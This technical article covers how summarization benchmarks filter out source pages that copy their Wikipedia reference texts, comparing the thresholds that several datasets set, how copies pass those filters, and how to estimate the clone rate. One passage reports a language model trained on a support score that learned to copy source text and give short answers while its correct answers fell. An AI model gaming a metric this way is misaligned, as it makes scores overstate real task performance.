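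The duplicates had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30 with three-word sequences and 0.23 with five-word sequences, and 19% of the pairs shared no ten-word sequence. The main reasons for the low similarity were cuts by editors and errors made by the software that read the scanned pages.

The researchers compared how well four methods sorted the articles into groups of duplicates. They scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for perfect groups and about 0 for random ones.

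| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| MinHash | 73.7 |
| Exact n-gram overlap for all pairs | 75.0 |
| Embeddings from a model trained on duplicates | 91.5 |
| The same, with a second model rereading the closest pairs | 93.7 |

Exact n-gram overlap was barely better than MinHash, so most of the gap comes from comparing wording, not from hashing's approximations. Training on duplicates was also essential. Without it, embeddings from a general-purpose model scored only 70, below MinHash. Such models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and that includes independent reports of the same event.

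The neural method was practical even on 2022 hardware. Silcock and colleagues used it to process ten million articles in 11 hours and 45 minutes on a single graphics card, while hashing took 3 hours and 40 minutes, mostly on an ordinary processor. On a set of about 13 million modern news pages from Common Crawl, the neural method placed 902,019 articles in groups of duplicates and hashing placed 81,994. Hashing used strict settings here because looser ones had produced many false matches. The researchers also checked samples of the groups that only one method had found. About 20% of those found only by the neural method were wrong, often because one article was an updated version of the other, compared with 44% of those found only by hashing.

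Clones of Wikipedia are easier to detect than duplicates in old newspapers because they contain no scanning errors and many are word-for-word copies, which containment catches reliably. A neural model should therefore have a smaller advantage on them, mainly from detecting rewritten pages. Large projects still rely on n-grams for most of this work. The Beam report, from November 2026, states that its method does not assess similarity of meaning.

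More recent tests show why embeddings cannot simply replace word matching. Kuntur and colleagues tried a multilingual embedding model on pairs from the Wikipedia reuse collection. English sentences at the same position in the original and the reused text had an average cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for sentences at different positions. The real gap between copied and unrelated sentences may be wider, because some of the "reused" texts were formulaic descriptions of different towns, whose sentences did not always correspond. On another collection, the same model barely separated genuine paraphrases, which averaged 0.81, from rewritten texts that had changed the meaning, which averaged 0.78.

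A high embedding score can indicate a copy, a paraphrase or a text that contradicts the original in similar words, so some projects combine embeddings with a measure of shared wording. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, first uses MinHash to remove claims with similar wording, then compares embeddings to catch the paraphrases that MinHash misses. When it removes training claims that match test claims, it sets a much higher threshold for embedding scores than for MinHash scores.

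## Setting a similarity ceiling

A benchmark's builder has to decide which similarity scores to accept for source pages. Pages with very low scores are usually about something else, and a model cannot write the reference text from them. Pages with very high scores are usually copies. The builder therefore needs a *floor*, below which a page counts as irrelevant, as well as a ceiling. Published ceilings range from 0.2 to just under 1, mainly because they apply to different measures and serve different purposes.

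### Why a floor is not enough

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Transforming Wikipedia into Augmented Data for Query-Focused Summarization*, set only similarity floors, with no ceiling. To build the WikiRef dataset, they collected more than two million statements from Wikipedia, each with a page or news report that it cites. The model has to produce the statement from the cited page. They kept a pair only if the page contained at least half of the statement's words, not counting stop words. They then found the combination of up to five sentences on the page that best matched the statement, and required those sentences to contain more than 20% of the statement's two-word sequences. These rules and some length limits left 280,724 examples.

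WikiRef can omit a similarity ceiling more safely than most datasets, because Wikipedia's editors usually write a statement from the page they cite. But its quality check would not have detected a page that copied the statement. Raters scored 60 examples from 0 to 2 on how much of the page's main content the statement conveyed, so a page containing only the statement would have scored 2. The average score rose from 1.33 in the band with the least overlap to 1.60 in the band with the most.

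*WebFAQ* (2025), a multilingual collection of questions and answers from websites, uses both a similarity ceiling and a similarity floor but applies them to different pairs. It applies the ceiling to questions from the same site to remove those that differ only in wording, such as two ways of asking whether Chrome has a free VPN. It applies the floor to each question and its answer. Filtering is harder for a benchmark that finds source pages by their similarity to the reference text, because it has to use the same score to exclude both irrelevant pages and copies of that text.

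### How AQuaMuSe selects its pages

AQuaMuSe is the clearest example of a dataset with both a floor and a ceiling on one similarity score. Kulkarni, Chammas and colleagues built it at Google (*AQUAMUSE*, 2020) to test whether a model can answer a question by combining several web pages. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For many of these, annotators had marked a long answer, typically a paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Kulkarni and colleagues used these long answers as reference texts and left out questions that could be answered with a name or a yes or no.

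The source pages came from a cleaned version of Common Crawl with 355 million pages. The builders split the pages and the answers into sentences and computed an embedding for each sentence with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The embeddings of the web sentences alone took up about 11 terabytes. For a sentence *l* of the reference text and a sentence *p* of a web page, the similarity score s(l, p) is the dot product of the two embeddings. This nearly equals their cosine because the embeddings have lengths close to 1.

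They kept a pair of sentences only if its score lay between the floor and the ceiling:

0.8 < s(l, p) < 0.99

The score of a page *d* is the sum over all the pairs that remain:

ψ(d) = Σ s(l, p), for every *l* in the reference text and every *p* in *d* that passed

For each question, Kulkarni and colleagues kept the seven pages with the highest sums because they found that quality fell off after the seventh. They also required a *summary recall* of at least 0.75, meaning that at least 75% of the reference text's sentences had a match on some page. A four-sentence answer could therefore have one unmatched sentence, but a three-sentence answer could have none. They accepted unmatched sentences because, in their experiments, the pages still held enough information to reconstruct the whole answer.

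The result was 5,519 examples with 33,760 different pages. About three quarters of the examples have the full seven pages. The average answer has 106 words, and its source pages total almost 9,800. The version that people now download is larger, with 7,725 examples according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AQuaMuSe*. The card's section on data collection is blank, so the published thresholds may not describe that version exactly.

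Kulkarni and colleagues say they set the ceiling at 0.99 to avoid exact sentence matches from pages that nearly duplicate Wikipedia. They did not compare it with other values, but they noted that lowering the ceiling makes the task more *abstractive*, meaning that the model has to write more of the answer in its own words.

As the formula is written, the ceiling discards pairs of sentences but keeps the page as a candidate. A page that copies the whole answer word for word loses those matches, but if another of its sentences scores 0.85, the page can still enter the dataset with the copy intact. The sum also favours lightly edited copies. Four copied sentences with one word changed in each might score 0.97 apiece, or 3.88 in total, which an independent article with two or three looser matches cannot reach. In one published example, on why people dream, the opening of a source page follows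 the reference text almost word for word. In 30% of the examples, more than 90% of the answer's two-word sequences occur in the source pages. Seven long pages will contain many common word pairs by chance, but a share that high suggests a lot of copying.

To test relevance, Kulkarni and colleagues showed three human raters a Wikipedia paragraph and one matched sentence from a source page, and asked whether the sentence matched some of the paragraph's content. Across 5,215 such sentences for 856 questions, the majority of raters answered yes in 85.18% of cases, and more often for pages with higher scores. This is decent evidence for the floor of 0.8 but not for the ceiling, because raters will also answer yes for a lightly edited copy.

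### The version with the answers put back

AQuaMuSe also has an *extractive* version, for models that select sentences instead of writing them. Such a model could not reproduce the reference text if the ceiling had removed every exact match. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore replaced each matched sentence on a page with the reference sentence it matched. This deliberately puts the answer into the source pages, which is fair because the task is to find those sentences among the others. Raters thought the new sentence did not look out of place in 96.2% of 500 passages.

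The best ROUGE-1 on the extractive version was 62.6, from NeuSum, a trained sentence selector. Hi-MAP and PEGASUS, which write their own text, reached 28.3 and 27.1 on the abstractive version. This gap of 34 points doesn't isolate the effect of having the reference sentences in the pages, because no model ran on both versions and NeuSum differs from the other two in design, training and type of output. TextRank, an older selector that needs no training, scored only 24.4 on the extractive version, below both of the writing models, even though the pages contained the reference sentences. A controlled comparison would run one model on both versions and change nothing else, much as Liu and colleagues changed only the selection step in their WikiSum experiment.

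### Ceilings on shared wording

WikiSum collected its pages by searching for titles, so its filter did not need a floor. To find clones, Liu and colleagues calculated the unigram containment of each section *s* of a Wikipedia article *a* in a page *d*, and took the highest value:

r(d, a) = max over s of |unigrams(d) ∩ unigrams(s)| / |unigrams(s)|

A page with r above 0.5 counted as a clone. Working section by section matters for long articles, because a page that copies one section out of twenty contains only a small part of the article's text but has a containment of 1 for that section. Liu and colleagues describe this step for the pages that Google returned, but not for the pages that the article cites.

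The rule applies to each page separately. WikiSum's average containment is calculated from the combined words of all the pages for an article, so it could be 59.2% even though the rule removed every search result above 50%.

Zhao, Saleh and Liu (2020), two of whom had worked on WikiSum, found that this filter had let many near-clones through. Most of these pages contained a small copied part of an article instead of a whole section. In *SEAL*, they therefore introduced a stricter filter for Search2Wiki, a new dataset in which a model writes entire articles from up to 75 search results. They applied the same formula to six-word sequences instead of single words and lowered the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.2.

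The lower ceiling depends on the switch from single words to six-word sequences. Pages on the same subject share many single words, so a ceiling of 0.2 on unigrams would discard nearly everything. They rarely share a six-word sequence unless one has copied from the other or both quote the same source, so even a low score is good evidence of copying. A section of 100 words has 95 six-word sequences, and a page exceeds 0.2 once it contains 25 consecutive words of that section. Those 25 words would account for about 0.25 in unigram containment, so the page might well stay below a unigram ceiling of 0.5.

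The new filter, which Zhao and colleagues describe as stronger, is better at catching partial copying but misses some pages that the old one removed. A long independent article can contain more than half of a section's words without sharing any six-word sequence with it, and then only the WikiSum rule discards the article. The researchers tried several sequence lengths, but the appendix describing the new filter doesn't give the number of pages each length removed.

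Oliveira and Costa (2021), in *PLSUM*, adopted WikiSum's ceiling of 0.5 for a Portuguese dataset of about 114,000 examples. They compared each page with only the article's opening section, which suits their task because the model generates only that section. The 0.5 ceiling is less suitable because opening sections in the dataset can be as short as 20 words. If those words are all different, a page that contains 11 of them exceeds the ceiling, and any long Portuguese page will match several through common words like "de" and "em".

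### A dataset that wants near-copies

*PerPaDa* (Mohtaj, Tavakkoli and Asghari, 2022) sets its ceiling at the very top of the scale. It collects pairs of Persian sentences and their paraphrases from the records of Hamtajoo, a plagiarism checker. Some users submit a paper, reword the passages the system marked, and submit it again. The two versions are near-duplicates, and the reworded sentences provide the paraphrases.

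The researchers first looked for pairs of documents by the same user with a TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.9 but below 1. They chose 0.9 by experiment and excluded 1 because identical documents contain no paraphrases, and probably come from users who got no response and uploaded the same file again. Within each pair, they compared every sentence that the checker had marked with the sentences at about the same position in the later version. They used embeddings for this comparison and kept sentence pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 but below 1.

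After clean-up, 2,446 pairs of sentences remained, with scores from 0.8 to 0.92 and a peak at 0.87. Since no pair scored between 0.92 and 1, the sentence ceiling removed only exact repeats, and a ceiling of 0.95 would have given the same dataset. A benchmark builder could not use this approach, because a filter that removes only pairs that score 1 lets through a copy with one altered word.

### Rules from 2025 and 2026

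Recent projects still use very different numbers for similar measures. *ContinuousBench* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic text generated under privacy protection, uses news articles from Common Crawl and removes near-duplicates among them. Its measure is close to that of Search2Wiki, with five-word sequences instead of six, but it divides by the size of the smaller text:

|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

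The news collection uses a similarity threshold of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for Search2Wiki, and removes the shorter of any two articles that reach it. The high threshold makes sense for news because it does little harm if two articles share a few quoted paragraphs, and a low threshold would remove a lot of original reporting. A lower threshold makes sense for Search2Wiki, where a few shared paragraphs can be a large part of the answer.

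*Beam Model Technical Report* makes the same distinction within a single project. Two training samples count as duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.95. If one belongs to an evaluation, the threshold drops to 0.80 to catch more possible contamination. Even the lower threshold only catches texts that are nearly the same throughout, since two texts of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 share 89% of their n-grams.

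Some new benchmarks with Wikipedia references have no similarity ceiling. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to write 100 recent Wikipedia articles from the live web, where there is no fixed set of pages to filter beforehand. They told the agents not to use Wikipedia. Before measuring how many of an article's facts an agent had covered, they dropped every statement for which the agent cited the original article. This removed a third of one agent's statements. The rule depends on the address the agent cites, so a copy of the article on another website would pass.

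### One case under six rules

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. The reference text is a 100-word article about a lighthouse, with a single section of four 25-word sentences. A search finds three pages:

- a mirror, which repeats the 100 words exactly
- an edited copy, in which someone has replaced one word in the middle of each sentence
- an independent article of 400 words, written from local records, which happens to use 44 of the reference text's words but never six in a row, or even five

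As in the earlier examples, no word repeats within a text and all words carry the same weight, so the word-based scores can be found by counting. For example, each changed word in the edited copy breaks six of the 95 six-word sequences, so 71 remain and containment is 71/95, or 0.75. The embedding scores are assumptions. Each edited sentence scores 0.97 against its original, and two sentences of the independent article match a reference sentence at 0.86 and 0.82. All other pairs score below 0.8.

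| Rule | Accepted range | Mirror | Edited copy | Independent article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, WikiSum | Unigram containment up to 0.5 | 1.00, removed | 0.96, removed | 0.44, kept |
| Zhao and colleagues, Search2Wiki | Six-word containment up to 0.2 | 1.00, removed | 0.75, removed | 0, kept |
| *ContinuousBench* | Five-word containment below 0.8 | 1.00, removed | 0.79, kept | 0, kept |
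| Kulkarni and colleagues, AQuaMuSe | Sentence embeddings from 0.8 to 0.99, summed | No pairs left, removed | 3.88, kept | 1.68, kept |
| Mohtaj and colleagues, PerPaDa | TF-IDF cosine from 0.9 to just under 1 | 1.00, removed | 0.96, kept | 0.22, removed |
| Zhu and colleagues, WikiRef | Unigram containment of at least 0.5 | 1.00, kept | 0.96, kept | 0.44, removed |

Only the WikiSum and Search2Wiki rules remove both copies and keep the independent article, and WikiSum does so by a thin margin. If the independent article were several times as long, it would probably contain more than 50 of the 100 words and be removed too, even though its six-word containment would stay at or near 0.

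WikiRef's first floor uses the same number as WikiSum's ceiling and almost the same measure, but it keeps pages that score above that number, while WikiSum removes them. WikiRef ignores stop words, which would change the scores somewhat. Neither team made a mistake, because Zhu and colleagues were looking for pages that support a statement, and Liu and colleagues for pages that repeat an article.

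The edited copy scores 0.79 under the *ContinuousBench* rule, just below the threshold. That project estimates its scores with MinHash, so the measured score could fall on either side. Changing a fifth word would lower the score to about 0.74 and make the copy more likely to pass the filter.

AQuaMuSe removes the mirror, then ranks the edited copy first. The copy matches all four reference sentences, so summary recall is 1.0, above the required 0.75. The independent article matches only two of the four. Without the copy or another page to replace it, recall would be 0.5 and the question would drop out of the dataset. The recall requirement therefore tends to select questions whose answers exist on the web in lightly edited form.

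### Choosing a first value

WikiSum, Search2Wiki and AQuaMuSe did not report how many clones their rules caught. Anyone building a new benchmark should treat their ceilings as examples and set an initial ceiling from the new data. This takes a day or two once the similarity measure is chosen.

The first step is to score all the candidate pages for a few hundred topics and plot how many fall at each score. With containment, most pages should have low scores. Exact copies form a second, smaller group near 1, because sites that reuse Wikipedia mostly copy whole passages. If there is a clear gap between the groups, the first ceiling belongs there, but edited and partial copies often fill the gap.

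A program can choose a cutoff from the shape of the curve formed by sorted similarity scores. Škorić and Palma (2026), in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*, did this to remove formulaic articles from Wikipedia in seven South Slavic languages. They gave each article the average of its three highest similarities to other articles, sorted the averages, and set the cutoff where the curve bent most sharply. This removed 58% of the Serbian articles but only 5% of the Bulgarian ones. Afterwards, the word frequencies in the Serbian collection were much closer to those in a general collection of Serbian text, which suggests that many of the removed articles were formulaic. But the researchers presumed that the bend separates templates from human writing, and word frequencies don't show how many ordinary articles were also removed.

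Another automatic method is to cut at a percentile. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) describes a system that looks for related concepts and keeps pairs above the 90th percentile of similarity within each group. A fixed threshold of 0.97 gave 30% fewer candidates and no measurable gain in precision. A percentile works well as a floor because it adapts to groups with high or low scores, but it makes a poor ceiling. It removes the same share of pages from a topic with no clones as from a topic where half the pages are clones.

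Reading is more reliable than either method. The builder divides the scores into bands, draws a random sample of pages from each band, and compares each page with its reference text. Suppose a trial run yields 10,000 pages, and the builder reads 30 from each of four bands:

| Six-word containment | Pages in the band | Clones among 30 read | Estimated clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
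| 0.05 to 0.2 | 600 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 150 | 18 | 90 |
| Above 0.5 | 250 | 30 | 250 |

This gives an estimate of 400 clones. A ceiling of 0.5 would remove 250 pages, all of them clones, but leave 150 clones in the benchmark. A ceiling of 0.2 would remove 400 pages, of which 340 are clones, so its precision and recall are both 85%. A ceiling of 0.05 would remove all 400 clones but also 600 legitimate pages.

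*VL-Dedup* (2026), which describes a system for finding duplicate image-caption pairs, gives a rule for choosing a threshold from such figures. The builder sets a minimum precision, and the system uses the threshold with the highest recall among those that reach this minimum on labelled examples. With a minimum of 80%, that threshold is 0.2 in the table. The right minimum depends on how much harm each kind of error does. One missed clone can give away a whole test item, whereas a topic with dozens of source pages can usually lose one without harm, so a benchmark can accept a lower precision than a project that cleans training data.

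The lowest band needs more than 30 readings because it holds so many pages. If one in twenty of its pages were a clone, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 21% of the time. The band's 450 clones, more than in all the other bands combined, would then go unnoticed.

A similarity ceiling is valid only for the measure used to set it, but researchers often borrow ceilings set for other measures. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which describes a way to generate new variants of benchmark items, removes entries with an embedding cosine similarity above 0.85 and presents this as a widely recognised, conservative cutoff. Its supporting references include works from 2003 and 2011, before today's embedding models existed.

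*CREDENCE* (2026) reports different results for the same range of thresholds. The project measures how often a model repeats itself when it breaks a text into separate claims. With an embedding model called BGE-large, thresholds of 0.85 and below produced too many false matches. At 0.80, the measured share of redundant claims rose by 10 to 11 percentage points because many distinct claims on one topic counted as duplicates. At 0.95, the share fell by 2 to 3 points, and the test missed pairs such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". The project chose 0.92 and describes the scores around it as flat. But the share at 0.92 was only about 2% to 4%, so a fall of 2 to 3 points means that most of the duplicates were no longer detected.

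AQuaMuSe's floor of 0.8 would not transfer to another embedding model. In the model that Kuntur and colleagues tested, matching sentences had an average similarity of only 0.63. With that model, a floor of 0.8 would discard many relevant sentences, and a ceiling of 0.99 would catch little except exact repeats. A builder who changes the embedding model, the n-gram length or the text extraction method has to plot the scores again and reread the pairs in each band.

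## Finding copies that pass the filter

Every similarity ceiling lets some copies through. Some pass because of how a program turns sentence scores into a decision about a page. Others pass because editing, cutting or translating the text lowers its similarity score. Benchmark builders can find many of these copies by checking the finished benchmark with measures the filter did not use.

### When a rule for sentences decides about pages

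AQuaMuSe drops sentence pairs that score above its ceiling of 0.99, but the page itself remains a candidate. The table shows invented scores for four pages compared with a four-sentence reference text. Each page sentence is compared only with its counterpart, and an unaltered sentence scores 1.00.

| Page | Sentence scores | Sum of the scores between 0.8 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mirror | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |
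| Mirror with one altered sentence | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mirror with four altered sentences | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 3.89 |
| Independent article | 0.86, 0.83, 0.81, 0.74 | 2.50 |

The filter removes only the exact mirror. The page with four small edits ranks first, and the mirror with one altered sentence ranks last, even though it contains three quarters of the answer word for word.

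A page can rank low and still be kept. Kulkarni and colleagues found fewer than seven pages for a quarter of the examples, and for those examples a page needed only one match in the accepted range to stay. Even an exact mirror of a Wikipedia article can have such a match, because another paragraph of the article may restate part of the answer.

A builder can avoid this by testing each page before dropping any sentence pairs. Rejecting pages that have several sentences with similarity scores above 0.99 would remove the first two mirrors in the table. Detecting the third requires a measure of shared wording, such as the share of the whole reference text that appears in the page.

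### The dream example

The AQuaMuSe example about dreams, mentioned earlier, contains a copy that passed the filter. The question is what a dream is and why people dream, and the reference text is a 79-word Wikipedia passage. One source page opens with the same 23-word sentence as the reference text, but without the commas ("succession of images ideas emotions and sensations"). Its next sentence changes "though" to "although" and leaves out seven words. Another source page is a looser copy that begins "Dreams are successions" and may come from an older version of the Wikipedia article.

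The table compares the printed openings of both pages with the reference text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The full pages could score higher.

| Measure | Looser copy | Copy without commas |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 17 words | 33 words |
| Six-word containment | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Unigram containment | 0.62 | 0.67 |

WikiSum's ceiling of 0.5 on single words and Search2Wiki's ceiling of 0.2 on six-word sequences would each have removed both pages.

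The copy without commas could have got past AQuaMuSe's ceiling in two ways. The missing commas may have changed the embedding enough to bring the first sentence's score below 0.99. Or that sentence may have scored above the ceiling and the program dropped the pair, but the page entered through another sentence, such as the shortened second one. The paper does not give the sentence scores, so it is unclear which happened. A slightly lower ceiling might have removed the page in the first case, but in the second the page would have stayed as long as the other sentence remained in range.

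Kulkarni and colleagues present this example as a summary that merges content from several sources. But a model could copy 54 of the 79 words from the two printed openings in runs of six words or more.

### Partial copies

Most of the near-clones that Zhao and colleagues found in WikiSum were partial copies. Partial copies can be spam, but people also reuse Wikipedia passages in quotations and summaries, as Alshomary and colleagues point out.

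A ceiling on containment allows longer copies from longer sections. A run of L words contains L − 5 six-word sequences, and a section of n words contains n − 5, so a single copied run passes Search2Wiki's filter as long as

(L − 5) / (n − 5) ≤ 0.2

The longest run of copied words that passes the filter rises from 24 words in a 100-word section to 104 words in a 500-word section, and 104 words is about the length of an average AQuaMuSe answer. For long sections, benchmark builders therefore also need to limit the number of consecutive words copied.

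Several partial copies can also add up to a complete one. Suppose five pages each copy a different 20-word part of a 100-word section. Each page contains 15 of the section's 95 six-word sequences, so its containment is 0.16 and it passes the filter. Together, the pages contain every word of the section. A filter that scores one page at a time cannot detect this, but the containment of the section in all five pages combined is 75/95, or 0.79.

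### Regular edits

Changing every sixth word of a text leaves no six-word sequence intact, so Search2Wiki's measure gives 0, the same score as for an unrelated page. But five in six words are unchanged, so unigram containment stays near 0.83 and WikiSum's rule removes the page. A model that copied this page would get a ROUGE-1 recall of about 83.

*Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) looked for overlapping text in the preprint archive arXiv using seven-word sequences, so it could not detect shorter runs of shared text. This matters little for that study, because the overlapping papers of interest share several runs much longer than twelve words. A benchmark builder has less reason to assume that copies share such long runs, since some websites rewrite the text they take.

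Few people edit at such even intervals. If each word is changed independently with probability p, a six-word sequence survives with probability (1 − p)⁶. Changing one word in six at random leaves a containment of about 0.33, still above Search2Wiki's ceiling. The copy would pass only if about 24% of the words changed. Using both rules closes much of this gap, but the unigram rule also removes some long independent articles.

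### Paraphrases and translations

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, has made rewritten copies of Wikipedia much more common. Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) compared 883,858 of its articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They split both texts into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and compared the embeddings of the most similar chunks. The 56% of articles with a notice of adaptation from Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90, and the others averaged 0.77.

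Some articles are word-for-word copies, including some without the notice. One of these, on an Indian power station, repeats a grammatical mistake from Wikipedia. Similarity is highest in the introductions, which is a problem for benchmarks such as WikiSum that use an article's opening as the reference text.

Other articles are paraphrases. Wikipedia introduces the American congressman Chris Deluzio as a "politician, attorney, and former U.S. Navy officer", and Grokipedia calls him an "attorney, naval veteran, and politician". In the printed excerpts, the two openings share one run of ten words and another of twelve, which gives a six-word containment of about 0.24. That is barely above Search2Wiki's ceiling. Both runs are standard phrases in political biographies, so an independent article might contain them too.

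Translation removes nearly all shared wording, but a multilingual embedding can still detect a match. When Kuntur and colleagues translated some of their Wikipedia pairs into six languages, the average similarities stayed close to those for English. They were 0.59 to 0.69 for sentences at the same position and 0.35 to 0.37 for other sentence pairs. A translated or paraphrased copy gives the model all the facts but less of the exact wording. It should therefore raise ROUGE less than a verbatim copy, but it would raise a fact-based score just as much.

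### Measuring overlap with the pages that remain

The easiest check is to compare each reference text with all its remaining source pages combined. Kulkarni and colleagues did this and found bigram overlap above 0.9 in 30% of AQuaMuSe's examples. They took this as a sign that the other 70% contained new word pairs, but the 30% are the examples to read first when looking for copies.

Some overlap arises by chance, so the check needs a control. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) compared human-written answers from ELI5 with passages retrieved for the same question and with random Wikipedia passages. The answers shared 54.1% of their single words with the retrieved passages and 40.2% with the random ones, so most of the single-word overlap was due to common words. For two-word sequences, the figures were 9.1% and 3.8%. AQuaMuSe's source pages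 are much longer, which increases chance overlap. A builder can measure chance overlap by comparing each reference text with the pages collected for a different question.

Removing stock phrases also reduces chance matches, but it can hide clones. The arXiv study counted a seven-word phrase as common if at least four groups of authors, with no co-authors linking them, had used it. A similar rule based on unrelated websites would wrongly count Wikipedia's text as common, because many unrelated sites copy it. The builder should count phrases in a collection with the copies of Wikipedia already removed, or in other Wikipedia articles.

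It also helps to know how much of the reference text comes from a single page. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, measured this for datasets in which a summary should combine several documents. They split each summary into short statements and used a trained model to find which documents contained each one. They then picked the document that covered the most statements and repeatedly added the one that covered the most new statements. In WCEP-10, a news dataset with ten documents per summary, the first document alone covered almost everything that all ten did. In nine topics from another dataset, MultiNews, where people had matched statements to documents by hand, one document out of four covered 70% of the statements and two covered 95%.

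High coverage identifies pages worth checking for copying, including paraphrases that n-gram measures miss. It does not prove copying, since a thorough independent article can include most of the content of a short summary.

The longest shared run is the easiest evidence to judge because a person can read it. A run of 33 words, as in the dream example, almost certainly means that one text was copied from the other or both from a third. If the longest run is short, that is weak evidence of independence, since changing every sixth word limits runs to five words. The *copy share* reflects scattered copying better. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of a text's words that lie in verbatim matches of at least m words with the source passages. With m = 6, the reference text in the dream example has a copy share of 54/79, or 68%.

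### A baseline that only copies

A copy-only baseline is a program that answers every item only by copying text from the source pages. For example, it might choose the passage that best matches the question and cut it to the usual length of an answer. It must not consult the reference text, which would give it the same advantage as WikiSum's "cheating" selector. If it scores about as well as good models, the benchmark rewards copying. Items on which it scores near 100 almost certainly contain a clone.

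AQuaMuSe has no copy-only baseline for its main version because Kulkarni and colleagues ran their sentence selectors only on the extractive version. Running the same selectors on the original source pages would have provided one.

The baseline's score also needs a comparison, because ROUGE gives some credit to almost any text. Krishna and colleagues found that repeating the question several times, or submitting the answer to a random training question, could score higher on ROUGE-L than RAG, a question-answering system. A benchmark builder can run the copying program again with pages from an unrelated topic. The difference between the two scores shows how much the source pages contribute.

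This baseline is still needed with a different scoring formula. Some evaluations count how many of an answer's sentences the source passages support, and a copied sentence nearly always passes. When Pham and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to raise this score, the score rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The copy share of the model's answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, while their average length fell from 74 words to 14. A separate measure of correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

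The copy share of a model's output can also help locate clones. If an answer is mostly copied from one page and closely matches the reference text, that page is probably a clone.

### Scores without the most similar pages

The checks so far find copies but do not show how much the copies raise a model's score. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) measured this for RETRO, a language model that looks up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. The researchers had removed training documents with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to a test document. They tested the model on Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity was 18.97 with a database of Wikipedia text that excluded the test articles. It fell to 3.92 with the full database of about 1.8 trillion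 tokens, partly because the filter had missed partial copies of the test articles.

To separate copying from other benefits, the RETRO researchers cut the test texts into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurred in any of its ten closest matches and divided that run's length by the chunk's length. They then recalculated the results using only chunks whose overlap was below a given limit. RETRO depended more on overlap than a model without the database did, but it still outperformed that model on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row with any match. The researchers concluded that leaked test text explained only a modest part of the gains.

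Later work disputed this reading. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) questioned whether eight tokens was a low enough limit and examined the loss token by token at different degrees of overlap. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) found that the gains from retrieval correlated much more strongly with the number of shared tokens than with embedding distance. Independently written texts on the same subject share names and phrases, so shared wording isn't always leakage. Still, the dispute is a good reason to report scores at several overlap limits instead of one.

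In a benchmark that supplies source pages, the builder can keep every item and run the same model three times, first with all the pages, then without the page most similar to the reference text, and then without a random page instead. If the score falls much further without the most similar page than without the random one, the model relied on that page. That page may just have been the most informative, so the builder should also count how many facts the answers get right. A large fall in ROUGE with little change in the number of correct facts suggests that the model had been copying the page's wording.

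This test only works with a model that uses its source pages. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the passages given to their own system with random ones, its ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Removing a clone would not have affected such a system, even on a benchmark full of clones.

### Labelling pairs by hand

People have to compare pages with their reference texts to find what share of the remaining pages are copies, because none of these checks measures it. They need a written definition that covers partial copies and paraphrases, and they should not see the similarity scores. Two assessors can divide the work once they have labelled a shared set and settled their disagreements, as in the study by Fröbe and colleagues. Taking at most one pair per topic prevents a much-copied article from dominating the sample.

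The builder can again sample by score band, as when choosing the first ceiling. Equal samples from bands on both sides of the ceiling show what the filter missed and what it removed by mistake. In this invented example, the ceiling is a six-word containment of 0.2, and the assessors label 20 pairs in each of five bands.

| Six-word containment | Pages in the band | Copies among 20 labelled | Estimated copies |
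|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05, kept | 6,400 | 1 | 320 |
| 0.05 to 0.1, kept | 1,200 | 4 | 240 |
| 0.1 to 0.2, kept | 400 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.2 to 0.5, removed | 300 | 15 | 225 |
| Above 0.5, removed | 200 | 20 | 200 |

Among the 60 labelled pairs below the ceiling, 15 are copies, or 25%. That figure is far too high as an estimate for the 8,000 pages that remain, because the sample contains too many pairs from the small bands near the ceiling. The builder has to weight each band's copy rate p_h by the band's share W_h of the remaining pages:

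p = Σ W_h p_h

This gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.095, so about 9.5% of the remaining pages, or 760, are copies. Of the 500 pages removed for being above the ceiling, 425 (85%) are copies, but these are only 36% of the estimated 1,185 copies in total.

With n_h labelled pairs in each band, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √( Σ W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h )

The standard error here is about 4.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 1% to 18%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where each labelled pair represents 320 pages, so a single labelling mistake would change the estimate by four percentage points.

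Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula is unreliable when a band contains only one copy. An exact calculation for one copy in 20 gives a range of 0.1% to 25% for that band alone, or about 8 to 1,600 pages. If the band had contained no copies, the formula would have given a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

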